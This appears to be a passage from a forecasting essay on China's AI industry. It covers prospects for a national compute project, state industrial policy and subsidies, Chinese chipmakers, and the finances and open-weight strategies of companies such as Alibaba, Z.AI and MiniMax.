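The government's plan for a national computing network comes closest to the predicted pooling. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* that China wants to spend about $295 billion on a national grid of data centres, mostly with Chinese chips. At the same cost per H100-equivalent as Huawei's Horinger campus, that would pay for about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or more than four years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

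Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity, so that fewer chips sit idle. This kind of pooling would help thousands of users share scattered chips, whereas a project like the one in AI 2027 would have to give most of the chips to a single developer, preferably at a few closely connected sites. The Five-Year Plan does mention very large AI clusters, but again only as something to explore.

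AI 2027 was therefore wrong about the date of the pooling, unless China is hiding a very large project. Such a project would be hard to hide because it would need far more chips than Horinger or any other known Chinese site has.

### What a national project would take

The government can put pressure on companies in many ways. During the crackdown it stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from listing on the stock market, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in America. State bodies also took seats on some companies' boards. In 2025, provincial officials screened DeepSeek's investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

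Most of these measures stop a company or its employees from doing something. It is harder to make rival teams share their best ideas and work well together, and the crackdown gives little evidence that officials could do it. Taking control of the chip supply would be easier, since officials can decide who gets Huawei's new chips and who may import foreign ones.

China's leaders would still have trouble reaching the scale in the AI 2027 scenario, where China pools two-thirds of its chips. Over a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count was in rented data centres abroad, where Chinese officials can't simply seize it. Without it, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's output for 2026 brings the total to about 2.7 million, not counting new imports or chips from smaller makers. Pooling two-thirds of that would give 1.8 million, about a fifth more than SpaceX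 has at its Colossus 2 site alone.

A state takeover would seriously hurt the companies' business. Chinese customers spend little on text models and AI assistants, so developers increasingly depend on customers abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Many of those customers would hesitate to rely on a company after a takeover. Singer and Sheehan warn that even ordinary Party attention can make it harder for Chinese companies to attract foreign investment and sell abroad. A company that gave up most of its chips would also have trouble serving the customers it kept.

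A project that took two-thirds of the chip supply would also work against the government's own policy. The government wants AI devices and agents in use almost everywhere by 2030, and the factories, hospitals and offices using them would have only the remaining third of the chips. China's leaders would probably accept this only if they came to believe that AGI was close and that being second would be a disaster.

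China's leaders could change their minds, but perhaps not quickly. ChinaTalk notes that both Politburo sessions on AI came about two and a half years after a foreign breakthrough, the first after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and the second after the launch of ChatGPT. A similar delay after Anthropic's Mythos Preview would last until late 2028. Two cases are weak evidence, and the State Council published its 2017 plan within a year and a half of AlphaGo's victory. Even so, a forecaster who expects automated AI research in 2027 should assume that China's chips will still be divided among many companies at that point.

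### Signs that it was beginning

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests watching censorship for signs of how China's leaders view AGI. In April 2025 people in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, even though the scenario includes a coup against the Party. But an article about it on two mainstream Chinese sites left everything about China out of the timeline. If leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, censors might block such forecasts consistently, and officials might promote a single approved account of China's progress. Censorship is hard to interpret, though, because writers often censor themselves and outsiders can't tell who removed a passage.

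Changes in where chips and researchers go would be better evidence:

- Officials reserve most new Huawei chips for one developer, and other companies' models arrive late.
- Beijing drops its preference for Chinese chips and buys as many H200s as Washington will sell.
- One site grows to several times the size of Horinger, which satellite images should show.
- Senior researchers leave rival companies for the same laboratory, and travel restrictions spread well beyond DeepSeek.
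- Several leading developers stop publishing their weights at about the same time.

Some of these signs could have other explanations. The new American rule on rented chips could delay several companies' models at once, and Alibaba might keep its best models closed to make more money. The first sign would be the strongest evidence if officials took chips away from companies that had paying customers for them, because neither AI Plus nor the computing network gives officials a reason to do that.

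## Whether state planning and money speed up Chinese AI

The Chinese state pays for a good deal of the country's AI, though its leaders have not gathered the country's chips into one project. It buys shares in chipmakers, subsidises computing time, backs start-ups and tells state-owned companies what kind of technology to buy. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Full Stack*, a study for RAND, that private companies had driven most of the industry's growth, with useful help from the state and some waste. Later evidence mostly supports this conclusion, and suggests that state money has helped most with chips and robots and least with the language models that forecasters watch most closely.

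### The tools and their budgets

Most of the amounts in the table come from Leia Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, RAND's *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), and *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), which the research firm Rhodium Group prepared for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

| Tool | Amount | Who pays and who receives | Intended effect |
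|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund (the "Big Fund") | 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024 ($22, $29 and $47.5 billion) | Chiefly the finance ministry and a state bank, to chipmakers such as SMIC and their suppliers | Chip companies can expand before they make a profit |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), 2025 | The central government, with matching money from provinces, to young AI companies | Start-ups get money at an early stage |
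| National venture capital fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), 2025 | The central government, through regional funds, to start-ups in AI, chips and other fields | Other investors add 1 trillion yuan |
| All guidance funds | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) committed by the end of 2024 | Every level of government, often with private investors, to priority industries | Public money draws in private money |
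| Computing vouchers | Usually $140,000–200,000 each | Cities and provinces, to AI developers | Small companies can afford to train and run models |
| State laboratories | Part of a science budget of nearly 1.3 trillion yuan for 2026 | Central and local governments, sometimes with companies, to researchers | University research turns into products |
| Procurement | Over 1.3 billion yuan ($180 million) for large-model projects in the first half of 2024 | Government bodies and state-owned companies, to developers | New products find their first customers |
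| Cheap loans for technology | A quota of 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) by early 2026 | The central bank, through commercial banks, to technology firms of all kinds | Banks lend more to priority industries |

These amounts overlap, and much of the money committed to the guidance funds has not been invested. DiPippo and colleagues, who count more broadly than Wang, put total commitments at over 13 trillion yuan by 2025 and report that the funds had invested about half of that, or roughly $900 billion. This is close to the $912 billion over a decade reported in City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds*. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023, so the state may have put around $200 billion into AI this way. The four biggest American spenders planned to invest more than three times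 as much in 2026 alone.

The chip fund matters most for AI. Its third round was as large as the first two combined. The first round had a reported return of 125 percent on its investments in listed companies between 2014 and 2019, but in 2022 investigators accused senior managers of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

The national venture capital fund starts with only a tenth of the 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) usually reported, and has to attract the rest from regional governments and private investors. Earlier funds often failed to do this. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 guidance funds in which only 26 percent had reached their target size by 2021, and only about a third had invested in anything.

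State investment also becomes shorter-term as it passes from the national fund to regional funds and then to smaller funds, which private investors usually run. National officials may plan for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five. More than half of the local funds have used contracts that force a start-up to buy back its shares if it misses a revenue or stock-market listing target, which makes the investment work like a loan. A company that sells robots can plan around such a contract more easily than a laboratory that hopes to build AGI. In January 2025 the State Council told fund managers to tolerate normal losses, but it is too early to know whether they will.

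Under a voucher scheme, a company rents computing time from a data centre and the local government pays part of the bill, usually 30 to 60 percent. The NDRC began to encourage this in December 2023. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) reports that Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Shenzhen divided its first batch of nearly 200 million yuan among about 40 companies in March 2025, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The average was about $700,000 per company.

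These are small sums for a model developer. At $2 per chip-hour, a $200,000 voucher that covers half the bill supports 200,000 chip-hours, or 7 percent of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. On the same terms, Zhejiang's largest voucher would support about 40 percent. Vouchers can help a start-up adapt an existing model, but they don't pay for a new frontier model.

The state laboratories are mostly local partnerships. The Zhejiang government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set up Zhejiang Lab in 2017, and Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory gets part of its funding from the city and Guangdong province. China's leading models come from companies, so the laboratories probably contribute mainly through basic research and training.

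### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

Some subsidies also favour Chinese hardware. Beijing's city government refunds 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent of the cost of foreign compute, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Customers therefore pay 60 percent of the list price for Chinese compute and 70 percent for foreign compute, which offsets a Chinese list price up to about 17 percent higher for the same performance. Lawfare describes differential subsidies as giving companies a choice with a predetermined answer, but that seems too strong for a discount of this size. A developer that has to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips could easily lose more than it saves.

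Procurement rules are stricter. Since January 2026, Chinese-made goods have had a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts, so a Chinese bid of 100 yuan is treated as 80. Government offices must also buy computers and software that meet "secure and controllable" standards, which in effect means Chinese ones. These rules cover only part of the state's spending. State-owned companies bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, over ten times as much as government bodies did. Officials urge these companies to favour Chinese suppliers too.

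DiPippo and colleagues point out that such rules move the cost of industrial policy from the government's budget to the buyers. When a state-owned bank has to use a slower chip, its higher costs don't appear in any subsidy figure. Chan and colleagues say AI developers must choose between better models now and protection from sanctions later.

### Why provinces build quickly and waste money

Beijing sets priorities, and local officials compete to show results before they move to their next post. A province that wants money from the national AI fund usually has to add its own. Officials also copy one another's successful policies and try to outbid other cities for companies. Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for an AI product that factories can use. Boullenois and colleagues found that the number of local policies with AI in their title rose from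 two in 2016 to 235 in 2024 and 584 in 2025.

Gui'an New Area, a development zone in the poor, mountainous province of Guizhou, shows how quickly state planning and money can get infrastructure built. It has more than 26 major data centres. To supply them, the local power company built five substations and 130 transmission lines, and it has started building a larger substation that will add four gigawatts. American Affairs contrasts this with American projects, where permits and grid connections can take up to a decade. Guizhou had cheap hydropower and a cool climate, but it also benefited from the NDRC's 2022 plan to send computing work from the crowded east coast to western provinces.

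However, a region can have buildings and power lines but still lack chips. American Affairs projects that Guizhou's more than 50 data centres will have the computing power of only about 47,000 H100s in 2026. That is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus alone, although the two figures use different measures.

The same competition also produced too many data centres. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western regions where national planners wanted them. Wang reports that many centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that more than 100 projects have fallen through. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, a chip company, is an even clearer case of waste. It received large amounts of public money despite being unqualified to make advanced chips, and squandered it before collapsing.

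China has idle data centres even though it is short of chips. A likely reason is that officials get credit for opening a data centre, while developers need thousands of fast chips that work well together. If a fifth of the AI chips inside China ran at a quarter of their capacity, the country would lose the use of about 270,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times what Horinger has. The true share of underused chips is uncertain, and some regions, including the area around Horinger, use more of their capacity.

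In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The NDRC has since made it harder to get approval for data centres, and in January 2026 the government introduced rules that let it cut its contributions to badly run guidance funds. But tighter control could also reduce useful competition. DiPippo and colleagues argue that the duplication Beijing now calls waste came from the same competition that made Chinese electric cars and solar panels cheap. Wang makes a similar argument about AI. After ChatGPT, dozens of companies built nearly identical language models, and their price war cut the price of using a model by more than 90 percent. Model use on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times that of all of 2024. Most of the leading companies in the price war were private, so state support doesn't fully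 explain the low prices.

### The record of Made in China 2025

Made in China 2025, which the government launched in 2015, aimed to make the country competitive in ten advanced industries. Chinese trade in those industries went from a deficit of $128 billion in 2015 to a surplus of $179 billion in 2025. The results varied a lot by industry, according to Boullenois and colleagues and DiPippo and colleagues:

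| Industry | Position after ten years |
|---|---|
| Electric cars and batteries | China makes well over half of the world's electric cars and dominates batteries |
| Solar and other power equipment | China dominates solar manufacturing and has a large surplus in power equipment |
| Ships and high-speed rail | Chinese companies compete worldwide, and exports of ships have grown quickly |
| Robots and machinery | Export shares have risen fast in the past two years, but the best machine tools still come from abroad |
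| Aircraft and medicine | China still imports more than it exports, though the deficits are shrinking |
| Advanced chips | China still depends on foreign chips and chipmaking machines |

China's trade surplus exaggerates what its industrial policy achieved. Chinese households spend little, so factories have to sell more abroad, and the International Monetary Fund considers China's currency about 16 percent undervalued. But weak household spending and an undervalued currency affect every industry, so they can't fully explain the large differences between industries.

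Electric cars and solar panels suited the policy because manufacturers cut costs by making more of them, and the state could speed this up by paying for factories. It also created demand for electric cars with purchase subsidies, charging stations and easier access to licence plates. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after the government began to reduce subsidies in 2020. The survivors had become very efficient, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

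Advanced chips are different because a factory that makes millions of older chips gets better at making those, but still can't print the finest circuits without EUV machines, which China can't buy. More money can fund attempts to build Chinese versions, but it can't replace the decades of experience behind the originals.

AI resembles both electric vehicles and chips, depending on the product. Robots and AI features in cars are much like electric vehicles, since they use the same suppliers and get cheaper with volume. Frontier models depend on advanced chips, so the record in chips is a better guide to them. Unlike chipmakers, however, model developers can copy a rival's methods without buying special machinery, which helps explain why Chinese models are months behind while Chinese chips are years behind.

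The state has also done much less to create demand for AI than it did for cars. Car subsidies were an estimated 342 billion yuan in 2025, about the same as the whole third round of the chip fund, while public buyers committed only 1.3 billion yuan to large-model projects over six months of 2024. The home market for AI may also be weaker than in advanced economies. Services such as finance and software are among the first to pay for AI, but services make up just over half of China's economy, compared with three-quarters in advanced economies.

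### What economists have found

Most studies of Chinese subsidies find that they make companies bigger without making them more productive. DiPippo and colleagues summarise several:

- Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) used company-level data and found that productive companies were less likely to get subsidies. Those that got them often hired more people, but their productivity stagnated or fell.
- An International Monetary Fund study in 2025 estimated that industrial policy had lowered China's productivity by about 1.2 percent and its national income by up to 2 percent, by sending resources to the wrong places.
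- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found in 2026 that subsidies explained about 22 percent of the market share that growing companies gained worldwide, and 60 percent for Chinese companies. It found no significant gains in productivity or profit.

These studies mostly concern ordinary industry, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They also may not measure what China's leaders care about most, since a government that wants its own supply of chips might accept a loss of 2 percent of national income. But the findings suggest that subsidies would be better at producing many AI companies than one that overtakes OpenAI.

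*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government and private venture funds that invest in AI companies. Private funds cluster in rich coastal regions, while government funds also invest in poorer ones. The companies that government funds chose had produced less software beforehand than those that private funds chose, but they grew faster afterwards.

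Private investors also tended to follow the state. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that 71 percent of the AI companies that received both government and private money got the government money first. Beraja and colleagues found that this pattern was especially clear when a company's hometown government invested despite the company's weak record. They think local officials know things about nearby companies that distant investors can't see, so the officials' investment is a useful signal.

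Companies with weak records may, however, grow faster simply because they start from less. A company that goes from two software products to six grows by 200 percent, while one that goes from 20 to 30 grows by only 50 percent despite adding more products. Private investors may follow the state because its support brings contracts and subsidies, whether or not the company is any good. And since all the companies in the comparison received money, the comparison can't show how they would have done without it. Stanford SCCEI also considers it unclear whether the resulting innovation justified the cost.

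Some of this money went to start-ups for reasons that had little to do with AI. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the growth of government funds since 2014 to a reform of the government budget law. It also finds that these funds focus more on manufacturing than private funds do, which fits a policy that has helped robotics more than chatbots.

The state may also have pushed private investors out. Government-led funds and state-owned companies supplied 81 percent of the money in Chinese private equity and venture capital funds in 2025, up from 65 percent in 2019. Boullenois and colleagues partly blame crowding out for the weakness of private investment. But the state's share would also have reached 81 percent if its spending had stayed flat and private money had fallen by 56 percent. Private investors had other reasons to leave, including American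 restrictions and Beijing's crackdown on technology companies. Part of the state's money therefore replaced investment that Beijing's own policies had driven away.

### What would have happened without the policy

DeepSeek's history is evidence against giving the state most of the credit. The company grew out of a private hedge fund, and provincial officials intervened only after R1 had made it famous. The state helped indirectly, since Chinese universities trained DeepSeek's team, but they would have trained engineers without any AI plan. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could also fund AI from their own large businesses. China would probably have had good language models by 2025 even without the national AI fund, which the government set up the same month R1 came out.

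The strongest case that state support speeds up Chinese AI is in chips. The first round of the chip fund came eight years before the 2022 export controls, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to wait for worse Chinese ones, so private investors would probably not have paid for so many factories. The controls later gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked, so American policy partly explains their growth.

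So far, by a rough calculation, this has narrowed the model gap by at most just under four months. Chinese-made chips supplied about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025. The calculation applies the earlier formula for turning compute into months and assumes that nothing would have replaced those chips. The real effect was probably smaller, because many leading developers trained on American chips and some of Huawei's chips contained parts made by TSMC. The effect will grow if the controls cut off more of China's foreign supply.

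The preference for Chinese chips could set Chinese AI back by more than that. Three million of Nvidia's H200s would roughly double China's compute, which is worth about seven months of progress by the same formula. If Beijing turned down a sale of that size to protect Huawei's market, industrial policy would have slowed Chinese models by more than it has sped them up so far. In return, China would have a larger chip industry of its own in the 2030s. The trade makes sense for leaders who expect a long competition, but not if automated AI research arrives in 2027.

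Robots fall in between. Unitree, founded in 2016, stayed fairly obscure for years. After the industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors. Wang treats this as a success for state direction. However, by then ChatGPT had made investors everywhere more interested in AI, so Unitree might have found private money anyway.

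### Evidence that would separate the two

If a city published its scores for voucher applications, researchers could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should otherwise be very similar. If the companies that received vouchers later released better models or survived longer, the vouchers probably helped.

The property slump offers another way to test the effect of state money. Many guidance funds relied on money from land sales, which collapsed after 2020, and some local governments could no longer pay what they had promised. AI companies in those cities lost state money for reasons unrelated to their quality. Researchers would still have to allow for the slump's effect on private investors and customers, perhaps by comparing AI companies that relied on guidance funds with others in the same city.

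The most useful evidence of how much the state contributes to frontier models would be records of who uses the subsidised data centres. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did much of their training there, the state's contribution would be larger than the voucher budgets suggest. It would be close to zero if most of the computing time went to small application companies or went unused.

Tighter budgets may also help show whether state support speeds up Chinese AI. Average government grants to listed companies fell in 2024 for the first time since at least 2016, and Boullenois and colleagues expect support to be spread more thinly. If developers with little state money keep pace with American models through 2027 while heavily subsidised ones fall behind, private effort would explain most of China's progress.

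## How Chinese AI companies are financed and why they give models away

Private money pays for most of China's leading AI models. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance fund AI from their shopping, games and advertising businesses. Start-ups such as Z.AI, MiniMax and Moonshot depend on investors, while DeepSeek was built with profits from its founder's hedge fund. These companies increasingly buy their chips from Huawei.

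### Shopping profits and share sales

Alibaba's e-commerce business made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan ($5.8 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026). Its AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, according to the Chinese news report *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). That loss had tripled in a year, partly because growing use of the Qwen app made it more expensive to run. Alibaba's cloud business, whose customers include AI laboratories, increased its revenue by 53 percent and made a profit of 8.8 billion yuan.

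These profits don't cover the cost of new data centres. Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan that quarter, and 34.5 billion yuan more flowed out of the company than came in. In August it sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI, enough to cover about two quarters of that outflow. Its profit had fallen 75 percent in the previous quarter, according to Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). Chief executive Wu Yongming expects investment to peak in 2027 and early 2028 and cash flow to turn positive in late 2028.

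The start-ups have no shopping business to support them. Two of them, Z.AI and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now have to publish their accounts. The table covers the first half of 2026 and draws on Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026).

| | Z.AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
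| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26% | 18% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Cash and similar assets at the end of June | $594 million | $1,323 million |
| Employees | 981 | 568 |

Gross profit, the revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, covered 12 percent of Z.AI's research spending and 7 percent of MiniMax's. At these margins, Z.AI would need about 8.5 times as much revenue to pay for its current research, and MiniMax about 14 times as much. If both kept growing at last year's pace, Z.AI would reach that level in a year and four months and MiniMax in two years. But their research budgets are growing too, and MiniMax's more than doubled in a year. MiniMax's sales have also sped up since June. In August its annual recurring revenue, a year's income at the current rate,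 passed $800 million, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026).

The start-ups depend on the stock market to fund their research until sales catch up with spending. By the end of June, Z.AI had spent 94 percent of the money from its January listing. In July it sold another 4 percent of the company at nearly 14 times the January share price, raising HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), over six times the listing's proceeds. These figures come from *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), which Z.AI published under its former name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Z.AI plans to spend 55 percent of the new money on research by the end of 2027, enough to more than double its research budget.

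That is a lot of money for a start-up, but Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend $4 billion in less than two days. The funding could also stop. In early September, Z.AI's market value was about $73 billion, roughly 260 times its annualized first-half revenue. Huxiu reports that about 40 percent of Z.AI's pre-listing shares and the core holdings of MiniMax's insiders can first be sold in January 2027. When a smaller batch became available for sale in July, MiniMax's shares fell 18 percent in a day.

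### What the spending gap implies

The four American companies now expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), up from the $650 billion in Chan's April comparison. Alibaba has been spending nearly twice as fast as implied by the plan Chan used, which was $53 billion over three years.

| | Alibaba | Four American companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
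| Plans quoted in April, per year | $18 billion | $650 billion | 37 to 1 |
| Spending from April to September 2026 | $17.6 billion | About $382 billion | 22 to 1 |
| The same, for the average American company | $17.6 billion | About $96 billion | 5.4 to 1 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the other two compare one Chinese company with four American ones and leave out ByteDance and Tencent. It is still rough, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and the cost of the chips Alibaba rents abroad may not count as capital spending.

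Under the earlier formula for converting compute into months of lag, a 5.4-fold compute advantage corresponds to a lag of about 16 months. If export controls make Chinese compute 60 percent more expensive, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the advantage rises to 8.6-fold and the lag to 21 months. Alibaba's Lin Junyang put the American laboratories' advantage higher, at ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

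Copying and good engineering have so far kept the actual lag to three to six months. It is less certain that they still can in 2028, because a data centre paid for this year will mostly train models in 2027 and later, and the gap in spending is slowly widening. The American companies' spending rose 84 percent in the year to the third quarter, while Alibaba's rose 60 percent. Another year like that would add about six weeks to the lag. If copying became much harder, the lag could grow towards the 16 to 21 months that the spending implies.

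Access to chips may soon constrain Alibaba more than money does. The company can sell more shares, but it can't spend the proceeds on chips that suppliers aren't allowed to sell or rent to it. In November, Wu said that changes in computing rules around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term compute target and its total investment. He expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent next year, slower than last quarter.

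### Huawei's place in the industry

Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chipmakers had 41 percent, according to figures Chan cites, and Huawei alone had about a fifth of the whole market. The Chinese share is likely to rise. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced it was halting all sales to China.

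Huawei has rivals in China. Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, will release a new chip in early 2027. But all three companies want model developers to make software that runs well on Chinese chips.

In August, Z.AI began running its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on Chinese chips, and it says it now runs models on a cluster of over 100,000 of them. The main difficulty was the chips' small, slow memory. Z.AI's engineers, with help from another Z.AI model, rewrote the software that runs the model and tripled the speed of the service on the same hardware. Z.AI says that for coding, the chips now cost about as much per unit of output as mainstream imported ones. It doesn't name the manufacturer, and its cost claim covers only running models, not training them.

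### A price war with few survivors

DeepSeek helped start a price war in 2024 by charging a thirtieth of OpenAI's prices, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). That May, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. David Lin describes this as "involution", a Chinese term for competition so intense that it wears out everyone involved. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut on its V4 Pro model permanent, and Lin expected its rivals to cut their prices in response.

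Price wars are especially hard on AI start-ups because each answer uses chips and electricity. In Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), the entrepreneur Li Di explains that serving one more user costs almost nothing with a phone app, but not with a language model. ByteDance can afford to sell answers at a loss for years, while a start-up that does so needs a new investor every few months. David Lin says the 2024 price cuts devastated the mid-sized companies.

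Z.AI's overall gross margin fell from 50 to 26 percent in a year, mainly because the company shifted from installing models on customers' own computers to selling access online. The margin on online access rose, though, from slightly below zero to 25 percent. Z.AI also roughly doubled its average price for online access between January and August, while customers' use grew more than 40-fold.

Z.AI's chairman, Liu Debing, says in Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) that the price of any given level of capability keeps falling, but developers can charge more for a model that does something new. Z.AI has both lowered prices and charged more for new capabilities. Its GLM-5.3-Flash performs better than GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, and costs a tenth as much.

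Price competition also speeds up releases, because a company whose model will lose most of its value within months has to release a better one before then. Z.AI released six versions of its main model in about 11 months. But a team that must release something every two months has little time for research that might take two years.

Companies also compete for staff. ByteDance, Tencent and others have offered millions to researchers at rival firms. Such poaching is easy because, according to David Lin, every leading laboratory is within a two-hour flight. Lin considers it wasteful when it replaces training new people. But researchers take what they know with them, so poaching probably also keeps any one Chinese company from staying far ahead.

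The government has done little to stop the price war in AI beyond curbing holiday promotions and new data centres, although it has campaigned since 2025 against ruinous competition in industries such as solar panels and electric cars. David Lin saw no sign of a minimum price for models. Low prices serve the aims of AI Plus. More than 30 provincial governments also back their own favourites among some 5,100 AI companies, so a province may rescue a firm that Beijing would let fail.

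### Why companies publish their weights

Despite losing this much money, these companies give away their main product, partly to build their reputations. A start-up with a famous model finds it easier to attract customers, researchers and investors. After releasing R1, DeepSeek became the most-followed organisation on Hugging Face. Its success persuaded several Chinese companies that had kept their models closed to publish them.

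Open weights also let a company reach foreign users without foreign data centres. A business in Brazil can run a Chinese model on its own servers, so the developer doesn't need any chips there and the business doesn't have to send its data to China. This advantage has grown since the American rule on rented chips took effect.

Outside developers also improve the models they download, and by October 2025 they had made over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese companies share tools with one another too. Moonshot has published details of the system it uses to serve models, and ByteDance has released software for reinforcement learning. Companies that are short of chips save a lot when they don't each have to solve the same problem. Published models also help chipmakers, who can adapt their products to them without waiting for the developers.

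Z.AI tells its shareholders that wide distribution brings its models feedback from real work. This is only partly convincing, because someone who runs its GLM models privately sends nothing back unless they choose to. The feedback must come mostly from people who try the free model and then use Z.AI's own service. In that case the free model works as an advertisement, and apparently a good one, since Z.AI's revenue from online access grew 28-fold in a year while it kept publishing weights. The largest models need several expensive chips, so most customers would rather pay somebody else to run them.

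Customers who use an open model don't have to pay its developer. Any cloud company with enough chips can offer the same model, so the developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it. This suits Alibaba, which earns money from its cloud whichever model a customer chooses. It is a bigger problem for Z.AI and MiniMax, which have to recover the cost of training.

### Uptake abroad

The strategy has worked very well as measured by downloads. Chan reports that Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama, once the standard open model, and that developers now base more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

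Figures for actual use also favour Chinese models, at least among programmers. Chinese models led traffic in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, according to Parekh. In August, Z.AI tested GLM-5.3-Flash there and on a coding service under the false name Ox-Alpha. Within a week it was the most-used model on both, and it processed over 62 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in six days. AI companies usually offer such test models free, so paying customers might have used it far less. OpenRouter's users also tend to switch between models, unlike a large company with a long contract.

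Chinese AI companies' revenue abroad is growing but still small. MiniMax made $71 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, or 61 percent of its revenue, from more than 230 countries and regions. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* attributes the company's growth to demand for cheaper alternatives to American systems. China's lead in downloads is therefore better evidence of how widely its models have spread than of who profits from AI.

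### Some of the best models stay closed

Chinese companies don't give away all their models. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, only through its own services. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only after customers had begun using it, so for a short period it had no competition from other hosts.

For safety reasons, Z.AI now gives only verified security researchers access to its models' most sensitive hacking capabilities. Its models have found 2,436 software vulnerabilities, the oldest more than 20 years old. The company also has outside teams assess each model before it publishes the weights.

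The financial pressure to stop publishing models will probably grow. Shareholders will ask why a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model lets its competitors sell it. But a company that stops publishing risks losing its users to one that doesn't, as long as there are several good Chinese models. Companies will most likely start selling new models for a few months before publishing them, while keeping a few capabilities private.

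### Cheaper AI for everyone, including competitors

An open model limits what everyone else can charge for the same ability. If the best open model is three months behind the American frontier, an American company has roughly three months to charge a premium for a new ability before customers can get it for little more than the cost of the computing. Even then, many businesses will pay extra for reliability, support or a supplier they trust.

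Open publication also spreads Chinese methods to America. To save compute, DeepSeek developed a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. Meta's researchers have built on it, and a research leader at OpenAI said it had greatly accelerated reinforcement-learning work at most American laboratories. American competitors with far more chips have therefore gained some of the efficiency that Chinese companies developed because of their chip shortage.

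The same openness gives people whom no company has vetted access to strong models. Open models trail the frontier in hacking by only about four to seven months, so a dangerous ability that an American company restricts to selected partners may be available to anyone within a year. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't recall it.

### Many companies, one supply of chips

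For forecasting, the capability of the best Chinese developer at any time matters more than the fate of a particular one. If Z.AI ran out of money, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba would probably reach the next milestone at about the same date, with help from some of Z.AI's researchers. A single national project could fail because of one bad technical choice, and one political decision could redirect or end it. China's private developers are much harder to steer because they have different owners, funding sources and ideas about what to build.

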